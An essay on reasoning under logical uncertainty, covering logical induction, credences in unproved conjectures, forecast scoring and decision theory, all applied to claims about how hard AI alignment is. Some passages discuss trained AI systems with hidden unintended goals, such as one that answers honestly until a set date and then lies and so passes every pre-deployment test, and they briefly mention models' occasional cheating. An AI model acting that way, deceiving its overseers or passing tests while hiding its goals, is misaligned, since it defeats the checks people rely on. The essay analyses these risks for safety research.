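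No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price takes to settle within a given margin of $1. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a price that falls outside some margin after that margin's deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem has a limit below $1. That would give a general method for deciding whether a sentence is a theorem, which Turing's result on the halting problem rules out for axioms like Peano's.

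The researcher could try to use the theorems about sequences. Let L<sub>n</sub> be the statement that the learning rule recovers every intended behaviour that a program of n bits can describe, whenever the data determine it. Each L<sub>n</sub> is easy to write down, and if L is provable, then so is each L<sub>n</sub>. In that case, the price of L<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches $1 as n grows. But she cares about behaviour of some particular complexity, perhaps n = 10 billion, and the theorem doesn't imply that the prices are close to $1 by then.

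Alternatively, she could treat L as one of an endless series of similar conjectures. If 60 percent of them are true and no efficient method can pick out a selection with a different share, their prices approach $0.60. This is probably the best support that logical induction offers for a credence like hers. But L belongs to many series, and conjectures about learning rules might have a different share of truths from conjectures about neural networks. The theorem covers each series in the long run but doesn't determine which one she should use on a given day. How well people's credences in conjectures have matched the results is a separate, empirical question.

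### Running the algorithm, and work since 2016

She couldn't get a price for L by running the published algorithm either. To check one list of prices, the algorithm has to calculate the trading firm's gain for every combination of true and false among the sentences the firm trades. The number of combinations doubles with each extra sentence, and the algorithm may have to check an enormous number of lists. It also has no way to prioritize questions such as L, so it would use most of its computing time on sentences that have nothing to do with alignment.

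Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare their work with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can carry out that method in full, but practical methods that combine the predictions of many simple models follow a similar idea. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a practical version of their own method might cover a narrow subject, use only very fast traders and find approximately stable prices with standard optimisation methods. They left the question of whether this would work well to future experiments. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they also promise good predictions about observations only "given enough time to think".

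More recent work uses logical inductors as theoretical models. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, discusses programs that can read each other's code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. A version with limited time does not cooperate if it fails to find a proof in time, whatever the reason. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the other program cooperates" and revise it as the search for a proof continues. *Math for AI safety* calls logical induction "one answer" to the problem of logical uncertainty.

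*what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes a project on trust between logical inductors. The inductors model both human scientific and philosophical progress and AI systems that improve over time. The project aims to work out when people can justifiably trust AI, and it adapts a criterion from philosophical work on when to defer to others' judgement. Claude did most of the mathematics and wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

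The post reports several large gaps between claims in English and the statements Lean had verified. A checked proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what they intended. The post also lists limits of the model, such as its failure to account for self-fulfilling prophecies.

### Putting L into symbols

The same difficulty arises with L, because a logical inductor can only assign a probability to a sentence in a formal language. The learning rule is fairly easy to formalise, since it is a program. But L also refers to the behaviour people intend, and to data from which an ideal reader could work out that behaviour. L might be provable under one definition of an ideal reader and false under another that sounds just as natural. The researcher's credence of 0.6 may then partly reflect doubt about which formal sentence she means, and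 no amount of computation would resolve that doubt.

Nobody can yet formally state the claim that no method within budget b yields a model that passes the test T, because the sentence would have to contain either T, which is too large to write down, or a shorter exact description of T, which nobody has. The claim otherwise looks easier, because it concerns a finite table of programs. The axioms of arithmetic would settle it, so a logical inductor's probability for it would eventually approach 0 or 1.

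D, the statement that the available data are sufficient, is empirical, so no list of theorems would settle it. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the printed list could also include observations, such as a webcam feed. A market with both kinds of information could put prices on all four of the researcher's cases, if she could define L and D precisely.

### Supposing something that turns out to be false

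The researcher may also want to know what would follow if L were false. For instance, suppose X is the statement that a certain test that needs few resources would detect failures of training, and she wants the probability of X given not-L. In logical induction, the probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. The definition sets the probability to 1 if this ratio is more than 1 or if B's price is $0.

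Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices given B form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added. This is a strong result if B is consistent with the axioms, because the new prices then have all the same guarantees. But if the axioms refute B, the result is trivial, because any prices meet the criterion. Once the refutation appears on the list, there are no open worlds left in which B is true and a trader's holdings can be valued, so no trader can exploit the market.

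In standard logic, once a theorem has been proved, every statement follows from its being false, including 1 = 2. Mathematicians seem able to do better. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, you would have gotten a sensible answer about elliptic curves, which the eventual proof relied on. They think a logical inductor would probably also give reasonable answers before it had the proof, since its prices would have to allow for both possibilities for a long time. But they have not proved this, and they list the problem as open.

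If L is a theorem, the prices of not-L and of "not-L and X" both eventually fall towards $0. The probability of X given not-L is the second price divided by the first, so small errors in the prices could then distort it badly. Suppose the prices are $0.40 and $0.20. The probability is 0.5, and an error of $0.001 in the second price hardly changes it. When the prices have fallen to $0.002 and $0.001, the probability is still 0.5, but the same error could change it to 0 or 1.

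## How well credences about unproved mathematics have done

A logical inductor's probabilities are guaranteed to be good only in the long run, which is little help in judging a credence of 0.6 in L today. The record of people's past credences may be more useful. Mathematicians have always had opinions about statements they couldn't prove, and in 2026 AI systems settled enough of these statements that we can now check those opinions against the results.

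### Evidence short of proof

Long lists of confirming cases are the most obvious evidence for a general statement, but they have misled people. Give each whole number a score of 0 if it is divisible by the square of a prime, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. Let M(n) be the sum of the scores from 1 to n. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that M(n) lies between −√n and √n for every n above 1. People have checked billions of values of n, and the conjecture holds for all of them. Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it is false, without finding an n for which it fails.

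Someone who skipped the checking and treated the scores as coin tosses would have done better. After n random steps forwards or backwards, a walker is typically about √n steps from the start, and one who never stops is certain at some point to be more than √n steps away after n steps. The same reasoning supports the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to the looser claim that, for any exponent a above 1/2, M(n) eventually stays between −n<sup>a</sup> and n<sup>a</sup>.

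Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied this way of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). One treats quantities as unrelated until one notices a reason they aren't, and then revises the estimate. For example, about one number in ln N is prime near N, so if N and N + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about one time in (ln N)<sup>2</sup>. That gives an estimate of 6,247 such pairs below a million. But if N is odd, so is N + 2, which doubles the estimate. Allowing for divisibility by 3 multiplies it by 3/4, allowing for divisibility by 5 multiplies it by 15/16, and so on. Together, the corrections for all primes multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, which gives 8,248. The true number is 8,169.

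In 1951 Kurt Gödel gave an example that combines checking with an estimate of this kind. The claim is that for every n above 1, at least one digit between the nth and n<sup>2</sup>th decimal digits of π is not 0. The first 100 digits confirm it up to n = 10. The next case fails only if 109 digits in a row are 0, which has a probability of 10<sup>−109</sup> if the digits behave like random ones, and failures at larger n are even less likely. Two years later Kurt Mahler proved a theorem about how closely fractions can approximate π. The theorem implies Gödel's claim for every n above 42, and a short calculation confirms the remaining cases.

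Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton later applied the idea to AI in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which tried to estimate how often small models would produce a particular rare output. Extrapolating from the numbers inside the models worked better than running them on random inputs. Sampling inputs that make the output more common, then correcting for this, worked better than either.

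People also judge a statement by how it fits with what they have already proved. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that tens of thousands of problems, such as finding 300 mutual friends on Facebook, are equivalent, in that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson argues that if P equalled NP, researchers would have had countless chances to stumble on a fast algorithm for one of these problems while designing algorithms for others, and they never have. Barak's *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012) also warns against "too much skepticism" about such conjectures, but the computer scientist Dick Lipton publicly recommends staying agnostic.

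Physical experiments can provide evidence too. Hacking's example is Joseph Plateau, a nineteenth-century physicist who dipped wire frames into soapy water. Surface tension pulls a soap film into a shape whose area no small change could reduce, so the film can show the solution to a problem that may be too hard to solve on paper. The films suggested that every closed loop of wire is the edge of some surface of least area, and Jesse Douglas and Tibor Radó proved this around 1930. But the inference depends on a physical assumption about soap, and it has to account for films that settle into a shape with less area than any similar shape but not the least area possible.

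### What 2026 settled

The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated as a claim about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. By 2020, computers had confirmed this for more than 12 trillion of them. On 20 November 2026, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic resolved the hypothesis, working with the company's internal Claude models.

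Someone with a credence of 0.95 in the hypothesis in 2025 gave the other 0.05 to worlds that were impossible all along. This wasn't unreasonable, since the Mertens conjecture also had excellent numerical support and turned out to be false.

Mathematicians were most surprised by how much AI could prove. Six weeks before the full proof, an OpenAI model had shown that there are no zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain that until then nobody could exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width, only from a region that keeps narrowing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens calls this a result he had thought "was complete science fiction". One could believe the Riemann hypothesis and still find it incredible that anybody would prove even this part of it. The complexity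 theorist Lance Fortnow had already separated surprising proofs from surprising theorems in a 2018 post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. He listed several unexpected proofs, such as that of a fast test for primes, whose theorems "surprised no one".

Computer scientists' beliefs about how fast problems can be solved did worse. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. Simple methods take about n<sup>2</sup> steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method achieves an exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places, for which simple methods take about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Vassilevska Williams's slides, *A Fine-Grained Approach to Algorithms and Complexity*, describe the field's typical hard problem as having seen "No improvements in many decades!"

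In October 2026 she and Josh Alman refuted both hypotheses, simplifying and strengthening a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. Many researchers had assumed one of the hypotheses to prove that some other problem was hard, so they had been reasoning about mathematically impossible worlds.

There had been a hint in an earlier result, which the complexity theorist Ryan Williams explained in an interview with Ryan Peterman. 3SUM needs only about n<sup>1.5</sup> steps in a "weird model" that counts comparisons and ignores other work. This doesn't give a faster program, but it shows that the number of comparisons wasn't the obstacle.

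The failure also made very little practical difference. For a million numbers, n<sup>2</sup> exceeds n<sup>1.9992</sup> by a factor of only 1.011, so the new method would save about 1 percent of the steps even if it had no extra overhead. The hypothesis was wrong, but it was still right to believe that 3SUM takes *roughly* n<sup>2</sup> steps. Anyone who puts a credence on "alignment is hard" should know whether they mean an exact claim or a rough one, because a theorem might refute an exact version and change almost nothing for developers.

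An algorithm also refuted the exponential time hypothesis that month. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to satisfy formulas built from short clauses must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) discusses the algorithm, which Fortnow expects never to beat the methods programmers already use. The strong version of the hypothesis is also false, because it implies the ordinary one.

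But some strong assumptions turned out to be true. The unique games conjecture concerns systems of constraints in which the value of one variable fixes the value of another. It says that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where nearly all the constraints can hold together from systems where hardly any can, so a fast method for doing this would imply P = NP. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow 2026) lists this among the October results, along with a proof that randomness doesn't help programs with very little memory. It also lists counterexamples to two well-known conjectures in combinatorics, Sidorenko's and Ryser's.

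Ten years earlier, Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) had named the strong exponential time hypothesis and the unique games conjecture as assumptions of which "we can't be completely confident". Fortnow thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them in the near future, but one has since been disproved and the other proved.

### Which statements get settled

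A person might conclude from October's refutations that beliefs in hardness are usually wrong. That would be a mistake, because some statements are much easier to refute than to prove. A single algorithm refutes the 3SUM hypothesis, whereas a proof would have to cover infinitely many algorithms. Fortnow made this point in 2018 against an argument that P might equal NP because researchers discover fast algorithms more often than they prove limits on them. Even if nearly all hypotheses of this type were true, the first ones to be settled would mostly be false. (The unique games conjecture is different, since one can prove it by showing how to translate a known hard problem into a game.)

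So it matters how many of the recent results are counterexamples. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share, 78 of 372, for the problems in OpenAI's October release.

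These figures suggest, but don't establish, a starting credence of perhaps 0.8 that a well-known conjecture is true. A conjecture can be false without having a neat counterexample, and Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that the line between proofs and counterexamples may be an illusion. For example, OpenAI's model needed infinitely many counterexamples to refute a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, which takes an argument much like the proof of a general theorem. The settled problems also aren't a random sample. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that the model solved under 10 percent of the problems it received, and the rest might have a different share of truths.

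A failed search can mislead as well. For decades, mathematicians knew only that at least four and at most seven colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to five with a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model later raised it to six by showing that any colouring with five colours could be turned into a better-behaved one, and that no colouring of the better-behaved kind exists. By an older theorem, some finite network must therefore need six colours. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, assumed at first that the model had found a larger network. People who took the lack of a network needing six colours as evidence that the answer was five were relying on a search that had covered too few networks.

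### Scoring the forecasts

The squared-error penalty from the accuracy argument can also score real forecasts, and lower scores are better. A credence of 0.95 scores 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.9025 if it is false. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

Someone with a credence of 0.95 in each of the Riemann hypothesis, the 3SUM hypothesis and the shortest-paths hypothesis would have an average score of about 0.60, which looks very bad. But one paper refuted two of the three, so they aren't independent tests. Even someone who is right to use 0.95 should expect to be wrong one time in 20. With 40 such credences and only these two failures, the average would be 0.0475, and no other single credence used for all 40 would have scored better.

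If a fifth of all conjectures are false, a person who gives every conjecture a credence of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, and one who gives every conjecture 0.95 scores 0.1825. Overconfidence of this size worsens the score surprisingly little, and both people do much better than someone who always says 0.5. This counts against complete agnosticism, at least for statements that resemble those mathematicians have conjectured in the past.

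Few people wrote down their credences, but Ryan Williams did, in a collection of estimated likelihoods for complexity theory. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) reports that he gave 80 percent to P ≠ NP and 50 percent to two classes of simple circuits, NC<sup>1</sup> and TC<sup>0</sup>, differing in power. It adds that data for other problems are "scant". Fortnow considered Williams's 20 percent for P = NP nearly 20 points too high. If P ≠ NP, Williams will get a Brier score of 0.04, and someone with a credence of 0.99 will get 0.0001, where lower is better. If P = NP, the scores will be 0.64 and 0.98. The question is still open, so nobody can say yet which of them judged the same evidence better.

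A number is useless for scoring if it isn't clear what it measures. The title slide of Williams's *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* has "~ 1%" next to the name of the hypothesis. That would score an excellent 0.0001 as a credence that the hypothesis was true, but 0.98 as a credence that it was false.

Polls are also hard to interpret as credences, because they measure how many people give an answer and not how confident each person is. Gasarch polled researchers about P and NP three times, with 100, 152 and 124 respondents. In the third poll, about 80 percent answered P ≠ NP (Gasarch 2019, *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now*). The result would be about the same if everyone had a credence of 0.8 in P ≠ NP and answered at random with that probability, or if four fifths were certain that P ≠ NP and the rest were certain that P = NP.

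Forecasts of *when* someone will settle a question are easier to score. In the 2002 poll published in Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 36*, 79 people gave a date for P versus NP. Five expected an answer by 2009 and another 12 by 2019. Treating the 17 out of 79 as a credence of about 0.22 in an answer by 2019 gives a respectable score of 0.05.

The unique games conjecture is a contrasting case. By late 2024, 19 people had forecast on a question by stanulamstan on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the Unique Games Conjecture be proved by 2030?*, and their combined forecast was 30 percent. The proof arrived in 2026, so the forecast scores 0.49, nearly twice the penalty for saying 50 percent. The forecasters may still have been quite confident that the conjecture was true, since the answer to the question depended on both its truth and the speed of progress.

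Gasarch's guesses show how much a scoring rule can miss. In 2006 he thought the conjecture would be proved by 2011, and in 2016 he thought it would be proved by 2026. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, adds that at the start of 2026 he expected a proof by 2046. He calls that guess "right literally but wrong really", because he had 10 to 20 years in mind and the proof came a few months later.

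The base rate for settling conjectures turned out to be far too low. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used a list on Wikipedia to estimate that half of all notable conjectures are settled within 100 years, and warned about bias in the list. At that rate, about two of 100 open problems should be resolved every three years, but 32 were resolved in six months. The estimate was a fair summary of a period when only people proved theorems.

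Credences about unproved mathematics have a decent record on whether statements are true and a poor one on when they would be settled. AI didn't change the evidence behind credences about truth, such as checked cases and estimates, but credences about timing depended on who would be looking for proofs.

### What carries over to alignment

The researcher can't simply apply a figure like 0.8 to L. Conjectures become well known partly because experts have tested them and expect them to be true. L is a claim that a method works whenever the data allow it to, and one failure would refute it. It might belong instead with the hardness hypotheses, several of which have recently been refuted, or with claims that a particular algorithm always succeeds, most of which are probably false when people first think of them.

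A credence in "alignment is hard" is harder to score than a credence in L, because people haven't agreed on what would settle the claim. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, but it has an exact statement. Suppose that in 2035, after ten years of expensive work, developers have a very capable system that seems to do what people want. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in hard worlds could claim to have been right because the work was expensive, and someone with a credence of 0.1 could claim the same because it succeeded. If alignment had failed badly enough, there might be no one left to score either credence.

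There may also be little evidence in the meantime that favours one side. If a theory on which alignment is easy and a theory on which it is hard both predict that today's models will mostly behave well, with occasional cheating, then observing this in any number of models doesn't change anyone's odds between the two. Changes in cheating as models improve should be more useful evidence if one theory predicts more cheating and the other predicts less, provided that both sides commit to their predictions in advance.

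The habit of breaking a vague claim into parts that somebody could settle does carry over. A researcher could write down credences for a hundred exact statements about learning rules, of the kind that AI systems now prove or refute in days, and check within a year whether about 60 percent of the statements she gave a credence of 0.6 turned out to be true. A good score would be a reason to trust her judgement about L, but a much weaker reason to trust her judgement about D, which depends on what data people collect, or about the vague claim.

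### Counting possible goals

When there is no record of past cases, people often estimate a probability by counting possibilities. The argument is that many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training, but people would want a powerful system to have only a few of them, so a trained system will probably end up with one of the others.

Suppose the target specifies a right answer, yes or no, in each of 1,100 situations, and training fixes the system's answers in 1,000 of them. There are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to answer the remaining 100, and only one gets them all right. If all of these ways are equally likely, the chance of an aligned system is about 1 in a million trillion trillion.

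Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same count would show that neural networks never learn anything. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs could label new photographs in an enormous number of ways, almost all of them wrong about half the time. Yet such networks label new photographs very well. Treating every way as equally likely assumes that the correct labels for new photographs are coin tosses, which is the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem.

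A defender can reply that we should instead count something like settings of the weights, because many more settings may produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. This is a better count, but it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the rule "answer honestly" has 1,024 rivals of the form "answer honestly until a certain date, then lie", each with a different date. If all 1,025 rules are equally likely, the honest one has a probability of about 0.1 percent.

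Now suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves its weight, and the clause about lying and the date take 10 bits each. Each rival then has 2<sup>−20</sup> times the weight of the honest rule, and all 1,024 together have 2<sup>−10</sup> times its weight, so the honest rule's probability is now about 99.9 percent. The two calculations use the same rules and data and differ only in the measure, meaning how weight is assigned to the possibilities.

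Joseph Bertrand described the same difficulty in geometry in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disk.

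Training does specify the probability that a counting argument ought to estimate. For a fixed architecture, algorithm and dataset, it is the share of all random seeds that lead to a system that passes the test T. A count that ignores the training process is like the first estimate of 6,247 pairs of primes, a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how the quantities are related. The known relations between primes changed that estimate by a factor of 1.32, but the relations in a trained network could change the count's estimate by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>.

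Pessimists can fairly reply that any measure that makes the intended goals common seems to need a lot of information about those goals, which has to come from somewhere. Almost no arrangement of a million bricks is a house, and houses are common only because builders have plans. But training data contain a great deal about what people want. The questions are whether they contain enough (D) and whether the learning rule uses it (L). Counting shows how much the data and the learning rule must contribute, but it gives no reason to think they fall short. Someone whose credence in hard worlds rests on the count alone should therefore revise it a lot on learning how training works.

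### When a training run is evidence about mathematics

A more direct way to learn about the share of seeds is to try some. A training run calculates one value of F, the function from inputs to finished weights. The run is also a physical process, like Plateau's soap films, so trusting it means assuming that the chips worked as designed. Engineers can test that assumption by repeating the run on different hardware.

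If developers pick 300 seeds at random and all 300 runs produce systems that pass, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all seeds produce a failure. With a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 passes would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. No one has proved anything about the other 18 billion billion seeds, but the evidence is still good because the developers sampled at random from the population the claim is about.

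Evidence about L is harder to get. An experiment bears on it only if the experimenters know that the data determine the intended behaviour, since otherwise the data might be the reason for a failure. They can ensure this in an artificial task by choosing the intended rule themselves and proving that no other permitted rule fits the examples. If the learner then fails, L is false, and the researcher's credence should fall from 0.6 to 0, apart from any doubt about the experiment. If it succeeds, the effect on her credence depends on how likely success was if L is false. Suppose success was certain if L is true and had a probability of 0.5 if L is false. Her credence then rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. But if L is most likely to be false because of a failure that appears only in very large networks, a small network would have succeeded anyway, and her credence should stay close to 0.6.

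Repeating small experiments doesn't solve this problem. A thousand successes with small networks, like the billions of values that fit the Mertens conjecture, all come from the part of an endless range that we can test. To draw conclusions about larger networks, a researcher needs a reason to expect that size makes no difference, such as a theorem, or a trend that has already held across many sizes and that a theory explains.

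The developers also have to recognise when a run has failed. Running F gives them the weights, but T is far too large to apply in full, so they use a shorter test. A system that answers honestly until the end of 2029 would pass every test of its answers before then, with any seed. All 300 runs could then count as successes while the true share of aligned systems was zero.

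## Making decisions when one of the worlds considered is impossible

Developers often have to decide whether to proceed before anyone knows what their tests have missed. Suppose the researcher from the four-case example faces such a decision. Proceeding is worth +100 to her if alignment is easy and −50 if it is hard, and waiting is worth 0. With credences of 0.3 in "easy" and 0.7 in "hard", she values proceeding at 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so she should wait. She should proceed only if her credence in "easy" rises above one third.

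The −5 is a weighted average of two values. If she saw a proof of L, her credence in "easy" would be 0.5 and proceeding would be worth +25. If she saw a refutation of L, she would be certain that alignment is hard, and proceeding would be worth −50. She gives L a credence of 0.6, so the average is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5. One of the two values applies only in impossible worlds, and she doesn't know which. A logically omniscient person who shared her doubts about the data would get either +25 or −50.

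The payoff of −50 in the case where L is false comes from her short description of that case, in which she went ahead and training failed. One could object that if L is a theorem, the case is impossible and its payoff makes no sense. A contradiction implies everything, so supposing L false would imply both that proceeding will earn her a billion and that it will lose her a billion, and logic alone would give her no payoff to use. But she would need a proof of L to derive either result, and once she had one, she would give the case no weight.

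### What a proof is worth

She could also first find out whether L is true and proceed only if it is. There is a 0.6 probability that L is true, in which case proceeding is worth 25. Otherwise she would wait, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 25 = 15. Her best option without an answer is worth 0, so the answer is worth 15 to her. The same calculation works for D, the statement that the data are sufficient.

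| What she finds out first | What she does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Waits | 0 |
| Whether L is true | Proceeds if L is true | 15 |
| Whether D is true | Proceeds if D is true | 20 |
| Both | Proceeds if both are true | 30 |

With these numbers, examining the data is worth more than settling the mathematics.

I. J. Good proved a general theorem about such cases in 1967. Suppose a person has to make a decision on Wednesday and can get some free information on Tuesday. By Good's theorem, on Monday she expects to do at least as well with the information as without it, and better if some answer she thinks possible would change her choice. If the possible answers are E<sub>1</sub> to E<sub>k</sub>, and V(a | E<sub>i</sub>) is the expected value of option a after she learns E<sub>i</sub>, then

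Σ P(E<sub>i</sub>) max<sub>a</sub> V(a | E<sub>i</sub>) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> Σ P(E<sub>i</sub>) V(a | E<sub>i</sub>).

On the left she picks the best option for each answer, and on the right she picks one option for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always pick the same option whatever the answer. For L, the two sides are 15 and 0. Frank Ramsey had the idea before Good's paper, in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another version in an article Hosiasson published in 1931.

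Pettigrew applies the theorem to logical learning by using the answers to a question to divide up the worlds that are personally possible for someone. She ought to reason about the question if the disutility of doing so is less than the difference between the theorem's two sides. He also proves a version for accuracy. With the squared-error penalty, the researcher expects a penalty of 0.24 for her credence of 0.6 in L, and settling L would reduce it to 0. To decide how much effort that reduction is worth, she needs an exchange rate between accuracy and practical benefits.

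A search for a proof can be useful even if it ends without an answer. Suppose a year's work has the same chances of settling L as in the example of Hacking's contract, 0.12 for a proof and 0.24 for a refutation. The chance of a proof adds 0.12 × 25 = 3 to the value of the work. There is a 0.64 chance of no answer, in which case her credence in L rises to 0.75, because a refutation would have been easier to find. Proceeding is then worth 6.25, so this case adds 0.64 × 6.25 = 4. The year's work is therefore worth 7, of which 4 comes from the chance that it finds no answer.

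The obligation to reason weakens if a person's credences don't determine how much weight each world gets. Suppose the researcher still gives L 0.6 and D 0.5, but has no view on whether they are independent. Her credence that both are true could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. If it is 0.3, settling L is worth 15 as before, but if it is 0.2 or less, settling L is worth nothing, because even a proof would not make proceeding attractive. Pettigrew holds that an option is mandatory if it is best under every permitted assignment of weights. By that standard, she doesn't have to give up anything to get a proof.

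*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem can fail for people whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers, under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Suppose someone's credence in L ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and she judges each bet by its worst expected value over the range. She has a bet on a fair coin that wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails, which is worth $0.50 to her. A mathematician who has seen both the coin and a proof or refutation of L offers to tell her whether "heads" and "L" have the same truth value. Either answer would make her credence in heads range from 0.1 to 0.9, because it would then equal her credence that L is true or her credence that L is false. The bet's worst expected value would be negative, so she would give it up. She can foresee this, so she would rather not hear the answer.

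*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when people state it without its presuppositions. One presupposition is that getting the information doesn't change anything the outcome depends on. A published proof of L could violate this condition by encouraging careless competitors to go ahead with poor data. The researcher's private calculation would then overestimate the proof's value to everyone else.

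### Reading impossible worlds off choices

Pettigrew asks what a person should do given the worlds she has left open. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, instead infers from her choices which worlds she must have left open.

He imagines offering someone either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit isn't in fact 1, the box contains $200 in every logically possible world, so standard decision theory predicts that a rational person will take it. But someone with a credence of 0.1 in each possible digit sees a 10 percent risk of getting nothing, and might prefer the safe $100 although the box is worth $180 on average. Choosing the $100 for that reason shows that she leaves open an impossible world in which the digit is 1.

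One could instead list every impossible world at the start, but Lipman sees three problems with this. First, the list grows quickly. If people can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, it needs at least 100,000 worlds, and the theory has to assume that a person with limited abilities can compare every possible pattern of payoffs across them. Second, the list may have to include worlds that are hard to justify, such as one where 200 times 1 isn't 200. Third, the usual theory depends on what people would choose after learning that the true world is in a given set, whatever the set, and some of these cases are absurd. For example, nobody has sensible preferences among three envelopes after learning that A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

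Lipman therefore asks only about choices after consistent information, and adds impossible worlds when those choices require them. Suppose L is a theorem. The researcher waits if told only the axioms of arithmetic, which she already accepts, but proceeds if also told L. The two messages are logically equivalent, so a theory with only possible worlds can't explain why she treats them differently. One can explain it by adding a world where the axioms are true but L isn't.

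The method doesn't work for every pattern of choices. Say that A *tells her* B if A implies B and adding B to A changes none of her choices. Lipman proves that a suitable collection of worlds exists if and only if two conditions hold:

- If A tells her B, and B tells her C, then A tells her C.
- A tells her several things together exactly when it tells her each of them separately.

If her choices after each piece of information also follow a numerical ranking, and a technical condition holds, she acts as if she were maximising expected utility over the enlarged collection. (It is enough for the technical condition that the language contains at least one contradiction.)

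The first condition excludes people who run out of time, such as someone who has time to reason from A to B, or from B to C, but not from A to C. The second excludes Kelly, who hasn't connected the two facts she knows about grizzly cubs. Reminding her of either fact alone would change nothing, but reminding her of both together might make her run. Lipman acknowledges that his conditions rule out some interesting kinds of limited reasoning, and these two are among the most common.

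Lipman's approach avoids a regress that threatens Pettigrew's. To decide whether to look for a proof, the researcher has to estimate what the search is worth, but making that estimate also takes effort, which she would have to weigh too. Lipman's theory only represents whatever people manage to do, so it doesn't require them to solve this harder problem first. But for the same reason it offers little guidance. It doesn't restrict the value an option can have in an impossible world, so the researcher can't use it to judge whether −50 is a sensible value for a case that could never happen.

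The more recent *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) addresses how such a person could learn to choose well. It describes agents who face many decisions, including bets on remote digits of π, and keep testing strategies to see which ones deliver the predicted rewards. This suits repeated bets on digits, but the decision to build a very capable system may come only once.

### Ten attempts and one fact

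Trying several times is a common way to reduce risk. Suppose ten attempts each fail with probability 0.5. If they are independent, like coin tosses, all ten fail with probability 1/2<sup>10</sup>, about 1 in 1,000. But if a single mathematical fact decides them all, and someone has a credence of 0.5 that this fact is unfavourable, her credence that every attempt will fail is also 0.5, however many attempts there are.

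Most real projects depend on both facts and chance. Suppose ten teams use the learning rule that L is about, and each has an independent 0.5 chance of collecting sufficient data. All ten fail if L is false, or if L is true and every team's data are insufficient. The researcher's credence that all ten fail is 0.4 + 0.6/1,024, or just over 0.4. Using ten teams instead of one therefore raises the chance of at least one success from 0.3 to about 0.6. Someone who treated the failures as independent would calculate 0.97.

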